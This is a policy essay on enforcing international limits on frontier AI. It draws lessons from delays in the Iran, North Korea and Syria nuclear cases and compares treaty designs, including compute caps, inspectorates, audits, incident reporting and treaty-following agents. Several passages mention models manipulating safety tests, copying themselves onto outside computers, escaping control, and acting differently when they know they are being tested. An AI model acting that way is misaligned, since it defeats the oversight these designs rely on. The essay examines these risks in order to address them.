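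On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote came 15 months after Iran was found in breach. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments behind the resolution called the report a mandatory step and said the board had postponed it to give Iran more chances to cooperate. Iran replied that it had broken no rules and that any lapse resulted from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

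*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the board met in November 2026. The IAEA estimates that just before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month but has not been able to for 17 months. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

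Force was much quicker than the legal process, and it destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working in Iran. It also left inspectors knowing less about the country's uranium than before. Governments that bombed or sabotaged a forbidden AI project could likewise end up knowing less about any copies of the model.

### Seeing a breach and acting on it

| | Visible breach | Official confirmation | First collective penalty | Delay |
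|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | December 2002: it breaks the seals | February 2003 | October 2006: UN sanctions | 3 years 10 months |
| Syria | April 2017: sarin at Khan Shaykhun | October 2017 | April 2021: loss of voting rights | 4 years |
| Iran | July 2019: it exceeds the deal's limits | July 2019 | September 2025: return of UN sanctions | 6 years 2 months |

In all three countries, most of the delay came after officials had confirmed the breach. Detection was the main failure in other cases, such as Iraq's enrichment work before 1991 and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Technical work on AI monitoring addresses that kind of failure. Better monitoring would not have helped much against North Korea, and an AI treaty with excellent monitoring could still fail if governments took years to decide how to respond.

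These three cases are among the worst on record, so they probably exaggerate the usual delay. Governments can decide quickly. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and acted on Syria within 37 days of the chemical attack near Damascus in 2013. Both times the event was shocking and no permanent member was determined to protect the culprit. A forbidden training run might not cause a similar shock until someone used the model.

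The United States and China can each veto any Security Council measure against themselves, so if one broke an AI agreement, the other would have to respond directly. The simplest response would be to resume its own training. The violator's head start would then be roughly the response time, about 105 days or 21 days in the example. If AI's value rises gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn think, a three-week lead is probably tolerable. But if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, or if the forbidden model is itself dangerous, the other country gains little by resuming training.

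### Removing the accuser and the veto

One remedy is to let investigations start without an accusation from a government. No state has been willing to make such an accusation by requesting a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let a new international agency monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when the data looked abnormal. They found that international agencies have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. But in treaties between two countries, the parties have done the inspecting themselves 95 per cent of the time. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that relied on continuous reporting to a neutral agency would therefore break with past practice.

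Automatic triggers shorten the first two stages of a response. They would have made little difference in the three cases above, because several governments were ready to accuse and the process stalled at a later stage.

The Iran deal had a remedy, usually called snapback, for the later stages of responding to a breach. After a party to the deal complained, the old sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help to restore them. In September 2025 Russia and China tried to delay the return of sanctions but won only four of the Council's 15 votes.

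Snapback ran on schedule once triggered, but a government had to trigger it. European governments waited for years, hoping to save the deal, and triggered snapback only seven weeks before their right to do so expired. Russia and China refuse to recognise the restored sanctions, which makes them easier for Iran to evade.

An AI agreement could use the same default without the Security Council. For example, if China accepted limits in return for access to better chips, the sales could stop automatically unless inspectors certified compliance every month, so the penalty would need no new decision. This would work only while China still needed the chips, and it would not bind the United States unless China could withhold something in return. America's departure from the Iran deal suggests that a government might also withdraw the benefits while the other side is complying.

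### Braking before the line

Wagman would start the response earlier. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets rules against money laundering. She thinks the United States and China could agree on a short list of catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves or escape control. They would then agree on warning signs that such a capability was getting close. Her examples include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate safety tests, and unusual jumps in the use of chips. If the signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, the parties would slow or pause certain kinds of development before anyone reached the dangerous capability.

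Under Wagman's proposal, the time available to respond would be the interval between the warning and the danger, rather than the length of a training run. A system that takes 105 days to respond would need at least 105 days' warning. Nobody knows how much notice her warning signs would give, and some would be visible only from inside a company. She accepts that evaluators working inside companies cannot by themselves reassure a rival government. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* similarly proposes early-warning thresholds for model capabilities, set below agreed red lines.

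An agreed warning line might also help governments cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, students cooperated well when they knew where the threshold for disaster was and badly when they did not. Governments can't know exactly where AI becomes catastrophic, but a treaty could set an exact point at which they promise to slow down. The treaty would also need a penalty for passing that point, because a developer who does so may otherwise suffer nothing, whereas the students who missed a known threshold lost money automatically.

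Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, draws on financial regulation to propose rewarding compliance with trust and market access, and imposing increasing penalties for non-compliance. She wants a coalition as broad as the G20 to apply them, since an understanding between two countries would not be enough. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, which encourages banks elsewhere to treat customers from those countries more cautiously. Countries on the milder list have committed to fix their failings by agreed dates (FATF, 2026). This kind of pressure can work without a treaty or a Security Council vote, but countries often stay on the list for years. It therefore seems better suited to making a government build a proper system of AI oversight than to stopping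 a training run already under way.

### When the alarm is false

The main objection to automatic responses is that they make false alarms dangerous. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Its satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. If the system had triggered a response automatically, the error could have started a nuclear war.

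False alarms would probably outnumber real ones in an AI treaty too. Suppose an agency checks 100 data centers every day, and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. The agency would get three or four a year. If a real breach happened once a decade, about 97 per cent of alarms would be false, even if the agency caught every breach. Governments that imposed sanctions after each alarm would soon wreck the agreement. A rival could also tamper with the monitoring equipment to halt a competitor's work.

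Supporters of automatic responses can answer that only minor, reversible steps need to be automatic. An alarm might trigger an inspection and a ten-day pause at one site, while people would still decide whether to impose sanctions or end the agreement. In the example, pauses caused by false alarms would take up about 0.1 per cent of the 100 data centers' working time. The agency could also wait for two independent signals before ordering a pause, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real breaches.

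A pause would also relieve the pressure to decide quickly. If a data center stopped on day 2 of a forbidden 90-day run, governments could spend 60 days investigating and deciding, and the run would still be 88 days from completion. With that time, they would be much less likely to make a hasty error like the one Petrov avoided.

The weakness is that the suspected government controls the building and may ignore the order. Its refusal would at least turn an ambiguous reading into an open breach. But North Korea's breach was open from the start, and the Security Council still waited until after the test to act.

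## Institutional designs proposed for AI

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system may be, but researchers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed institutions that could set such limits, or at least make them easier to agree on later. Their proposals range from a near-total halt on development to software designed not to break a treaty.

### A cap on development

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the strictest of these designs. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

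The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a level that several published models had already passed by 2025. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could use more than $10^{23}$ operations to train them further. New runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

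Parties would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored sites. This rule supports the cap. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would reach the cap only after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

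But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, after two years the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about 200 days. The draft would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would handle the daily work and could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but these changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. This procedure addresses the problem of slow rule changes better than any existing treaty does, since even the Montreal Protocol's quick adjustments take about 14 months.

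The draft is weaker on detecting and responding to a breach by either of its two leading members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection would need the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. The other country could still take the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centers. Parties would promise not to retaliate against such an action if it was necessary and proportionate, but a nuclear power would probably break that promise if its own data center were bombed.

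The plan would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who could train a model of any size, and would interview AI researchers and track their employment. Other parties could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips. A state without frontier AI would therefore have to accept inspectors to get hardware it can now buy freely.

MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but otherwise governments would have taken on these powers to prevent a danger that was not imminent.

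In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly decide how fast frontier AI is developed. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It could make a limit more legitimate, but governments would still have to enforce it.

The consensus rule would also let either the United States or China keep the cap in force for everyone, even if it proved far too strict. MIRI regards this as a strength because it protects the cap from short-term pressure to weaken it. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

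### Warning without a cap

Daley's sample agreement would let both countries train any model they liked, provided they declared any run above a set size beforehand and let the other side monitor it. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. If the records did not match the chip inventories, the joint secretariat could ask for access to the site. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, and penalties would rise in steps, from closer inspection to loss of market access.

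Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap, but it requires less of each government. He thinks it could suit both countries if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if a surprise would harm each more than secrecy would help it. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will carry out a secret training run and force it into an emergency programme, a loss of 60 points. Reliable warning is then worth 30 points. The country should sign if hiding its own runs is worth 20 points, but not if it hopes a hidden run will win it a monopoly worth 450.

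An encouraging precedent from nuclear history is the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of their long-range missiles. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. Rivals may therefore keep up a warning system after they stop accepting inspections, partly because each has its own reasons to avoid a false alarm.

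Notice of a missile launch reassures the other side, however, whereas notice of a huge training run may alarm it. A government that learns its rival is about to start one might hurry to start its own. Daley's agreement also provides no way to stop a declared run that is itself dangerous. It would therefore reduce surprise but do little about accidents or loss of control.

The declaration threshold would also go out of date as training methods improved. This would matter less than under a cap, because governments can lower a reporting threshold without forbidding anything. The burden on other countries would be moderate. Daley notes that a working system would need the cooperation of every state that hosts relevant chips or cloud services, including many with no frontier developer.

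### A new inspectorate

To study who should do the inspecting, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and an international institution did the inspecting in 4.9 per cent. In treaties among many countries, institutions did the inspecting in 47.4 per cent of cases.

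The number of parties explains much of the difference. If each of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention inspected all the others, there would be more than 37,000 pairings of inspector and host. A shared institution makes these pairings unnecessary, and an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as politically motivated.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new organisation for AI instead of extra duties for the IAEA. It would deal with industry much as the OPCW does and model its technical structure on the worldwide sensor network of the nuclear test ban. Its main layer would be a permanent monitoring network that draws on power-grid data, chip exports, cloud-use patterns and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, and also at a party's request or when the data looked unusual. The final layer would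 be challenge inspections that are triggered automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

They also want the treaty to forbid countries from interfering with each other's satellites and sensors. They consider this new for a multilateral agreement because all ten such clauses in their data come from treaties between two countries. However, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a multilateral agreement that is not yet in force, contains a similar clause.

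An inspectorate addresses the difficulty of observing AI more fully than the other designs do, but it is only part of a treaty. The proposal does not specify what AI developers may do, so the same organisation could support a cap, a system of declarations or something else. It would speed up detection but not governments' decisions about how to respond.

An international AI inspectorate would be hard to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people. Matching industry pay for 100 inspectors would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. Governments could easily afford this if they took the danger seriously, though they might resist paying international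 officials far more than their own.

Chemical inspectors have also been able to keep largely the same procedures since 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. An agency that needed all its members' consent for each new procedure would soon be using outdated ones. Past treaties support using an institution for a worldwide agreement, but they also suggest that the United States and China would each want their own people in the other's data centers, an arrangement that MIRI's draft provides for.

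### Audits as a condition of development

Another approach would let development continue only while it passes outside inspection. Martin and Kelly propose constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. States could verify compliance, companies could report on it, and independent auditors could check it. Unlike a cap on training, these constraints would still apply after a model is finished.

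Scholefield and colleagues recommend a similar treaty. It would set a compute threshold above which developers would face strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the security protecting its weights from theft, and how the company makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

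This design can adapt quickly because auditors could revise their tests without a new treaty. It also addresses danger more directly than a compute limit does, since a large but harmless model could go ahead. The power to order a pause allows a quick response, at least where the developer obeys.

It would be difficult to decide who should have the power to pause a company. If only the American institute could pause an American company, China would have little reason to trust the result, but Congress would probably object to giving a foreign body that power. The network of institutes that governments launched in 2024 did not include China, so it could not perform this role for both leading countries without a major change in membership.

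Auditors may also depend financially on the companies they check. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid the company's debts. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by having governments choose and pay the auditors, but even honest auditors could miss a dangerous ability in an AI system. Large companies could also afford audits more easily than small competitors, which would strengthen the leading firms.

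### A coalition without the great powers

The United States and China could take a long time to agree, but some treaties have started without the strongest states. Wan and colleagues give the example of cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later injure civilians. Talks under a UN weapons convention had stalled because any state could block a decision, so in 2007 a group of governments began separate negotiations, known as the Oslo Process.

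The organisers changed four things: governments committed to a shared goal before talks began, worked to a two-year deadline, could decide by vote, and admitted campaign groups to the negotiations. The governments adopted a treaty in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010.

Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their current war. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty still made using them more damaging to a country's reputation. That effect has limits, since the United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania, which feared Russia, left the treaty in 2025.

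Wan and colleagues recommend this process for autonomous weapons, which it suits better than frontier AI. Each army that gives up cluster munitions removes some of the danger, whatever the others do, but a ban on frontier training among countries that do none would remove almost no danger. A coalition of those countries would move fast and its members would readily consent, but it would have no right to inspect frontier developers elsewhere and little means of stopping them.

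A coalition on AI could have one advantage that the Oslo governments lacked, because several middle-sized powers control things that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make much of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. These countries could limit sales to buyers who accept inspection, and the European Union could restrict access to its large market. But they rely on the United States for protection, and ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could put heavy pressure on them. The coalition would be most useful for writing rules that larger states might adopt later, perhaps after an accident.

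### Reporting incidents like outbreaks

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), published two days after the September 2026 Washington summit, criticised the new US-China channel for AI incidents. By several accounts, the channel was just an open line between the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff. Yang thinks the Cold War hotline is the wrong model for most AI risk because AI models spread, whereas nuclear weapons belong to a few states and stay in known places. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority by September. A serious incident could therefore begin almost anywhere.

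The existing system for disease shows how early warning might work. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government assesses whether an unusual outbreak is serious, is unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also ask the government to confirm or deny unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or newspapers.

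An AI version could use similar questions. If a model copied itself onto outside computers, for example, the incident would be serious, unexpected and able to cross borders. General questions like these can cover incidents that nobody foresaw, so the rules would go out of date slowly. The system would also impose little on governments, because it would not restrict what they build.

Countries that report honestly may suffer for it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. If a government reported an AI incident, its companies might similarly lose customers, and the report would reveal a weakness that others could exploit. China concealed the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003. Governments adopted the current International Health Regulations in 2005, partly in response,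 but the regulations cannot force a state to report honestly.

The burden on poorer countries could also be considerable. The health regulations require every state to build the ability to detect outbreaks, and only about a fifth of countries said they had done so by the original deadline in 2012. An AI agency would need to offer technical help, or most of its reports would come from a few rich countries. Even if every country reported, the agency would learn of a danger only after something had gone wrong. Reports could help contain an incident that spreads over weeks, but would come too late for one that does its damage in hours.

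### Conventions, certificates and voluntary standards

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable a system may be or provide for inspections like those used in arms control. Instead, parties report to one another on what they have done.

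GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) traces the weak points of the Council of Europe's AI convention to compromises in the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and they can choose how to deal with private companies. Ukraine, for example, declared it would use "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's obligations to companies directly, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China did not take part. GPPi adds that the compromises also made the convention more adaptable to new technology and easier for countries around the world to join.

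The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention when Albania signed in June 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states. The European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. In June 2026 the treaty database still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

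The convention is general enough to accommodate rapid change, and states consent to it because it exempts what they care about most. It would not cover a military training run, for example. It may help a stricter treaty mainly by creating a regular meeting of governments and some shared legal language.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries according to how well they regulate AI. Members could refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. This would put more pressure on governments to regulate AI without requiring international inspections of every developer.

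Aviation already has a similar system. In May 2021 the American aviation authority downgraded Mexico's safety regulator, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico improved its oversight and regained the top rating in September 2023. The threat of lost business can change how a government regulates, but in this case it took more than two years. The pressure worked because Mexican airlines needed the American market more than the United States needed them. China and the United States are both large enough to resist such pressure, so certification would burden countries without frontier AI most, since they would have to build expensive regulators to keep their access to trade. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, so it would not cover military projects.

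Voluntary standards are even less demanding. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path towards self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can revise such standards in weeks, faster than any treaty can be revised, but they can also abandon them just as quickly. A promise by American companies to their own government also gives China no way to check that they keep it. Voluntary standards could still supply tested rules for a later treaty, much as the seismologists' experiments did for the test ban.

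### AI agents that obey treaties

The least familiar proposal would build treaty compliance into the AI systems that governments use. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

Before acting, such an agent would check its goal and plan for possible conflicts with the treaty, find the relevant provision and consider what the words could reasonably mean. If the text was unclear, it could consult other legal sources or past rulings by a body the parties had set up. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach. If the likelihood exceeded a level the parties had agreed on, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

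The appeal is clearest for deniable violations. A government's AI agent that is loyal but indifferent to law might attack a foreign network because it judged that the attack would benefit its government. Other countries could not tell whether an official had ordered it. If every party's agents reliably refused to carry out such attacks, each government's promises would be more credible, and inspectors would have less need to examine its operations. Refusal would also stop a breach before it happened, whereas inspection and punishment can only respond afterward.

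Current models can do some of the legal work. In the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest for law students, judges gave average to superior scores to arguments they did not know were written by AI, though they found the legal analysis weak. *Treaty-Following AI* also describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary international law. When the researchers pressed the models on how they had reached their own answers, they found that the models had used a different and unsuitable method.

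The proposal relies partly on an agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its decision. Models have also behaved differently when they recognised that someone was testing them. Even a small error rate would be serious across many decisions. If a government's agents made a million decisions a day and misjudged one in 10,000, they could break the treaty 100 times a day.

The other parties would also need to verify that a government was running the agents it had declared, with the treaty still in place, and had not moved forbidden work to a different system. This is similar to checking what a data center is computing. An agent that obeys a badly written rule may apply it more rigidly than a human official would, so the parties would need a quick way to correct mistakes. Because the design governs how states use AI, not how capable they make it, it is best seen as a supplement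 to other agreements.

### Comparing and combining the designs

| Design | Can the rules keep up? | Can others see a breach? | Would leading states accept it? | Could a response come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on development | Yes, if Washington and Beijing agree on each change | Large clusters, yes; secret research, often not | Only if both fear superintelligence more than losing the race | Doubtful if the United States or China is the violator |
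| Declared training runs | Fairly well: a reporting threshold is easy to lower | Large runs, yes; scattered ones, less so | Plausible while neither expects a lasting lead | Gives early warning but cannot stop a declared run |
| New inspectorate | Only if it can revise its own procedures | Yes at declared sites, partly elsewhere | Uncertain: rivals usually inspect each other | Detects sooner, but governments still decide |
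| Audited development | Yes: auditors can update their tests | Yes inside cooperating companies | Difficult if foreigners can order a pause | Yes, where developers obey |
| Coalition without great powers | Yes: members can vote | Only among members | They need not join | No, unless members control vital supplies |
| Incident reporting | Yes: general questions cover new events | Only what victims notice or governments admit | Yes: it costs little | Only for harm that spreads slowly |
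| Convention, certificates, voluntary standards | Yes, because they are general or easy to revise | Rarely | Yes, with exemptions | No: pressure takes years |
| Treaty-following agents | Fairly well: a written rule can cover new acts | Hard to confirm which agents a state runs | Possible if both sides adopt them | Yes, if the agents reliably refuse |

The designs that leading states would accept most readily do the least to address a dangerous training run. Governments could therefore begin with the easier ones and add stricter rules later. In a hypothetical sequence in MIRI's draft, the United States and China would first make joint declarations and begin research on verification. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce major training runs in advance. They would negotiate the cap and test ways of verifying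 it only after these steps. Once the cap was in force, they would work on the problems that superintelligence raises and eventually develop it safely.

The second of those steps closely resembles Daley's agreement, so supporters of a cap and supporters of warning could work together for some time. Incident reporting would fit at the same stage, since the two governments already have a channel, though a limited one. An inspectorate could begin by comparing declarations with chip records and later enforce a cap with much of the same equipment. Auditors could examine the models that declared runs produce. Meanwhile, a coalition of smaller states could adopt certification and use access to its markets to draw others in.

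Some parts of these proposals conflict. MIRI's plan to give Washington and Beijing all the technical body's information conflicts with Daley's demand for minimal disclosure. A worldwide organisation in which members vote would also conflict with a council in which two countries must agree. The second conflict is probably easier to settle. For example, all members could decide on incident reporting and safety standards, while the two leading countries control the rules for their own largest data centers. Smaller states might accept this in return for technical help and access to chips.

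Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three broad options: stopping the spread of the technology, verified limits, and a single international monopoly on advanced AI. They concluded that it was too early to know which was most feasible, but some steps would help under all three. Plausible examples are good records of where chips are and tested methods of checking their use.

Building in stages has a drawback, however, because the technology keeps advancing in the meantime. If training methods keep improving, a cap set at today's level would be far too high after four years spent on the early stages. MIRI also warns that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would have to control its use as well. A first agreement on warning could allow for this by setting a date for talks on the next stage, or by specifying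 that one of the warning signs Wagman suggests would trigger them.
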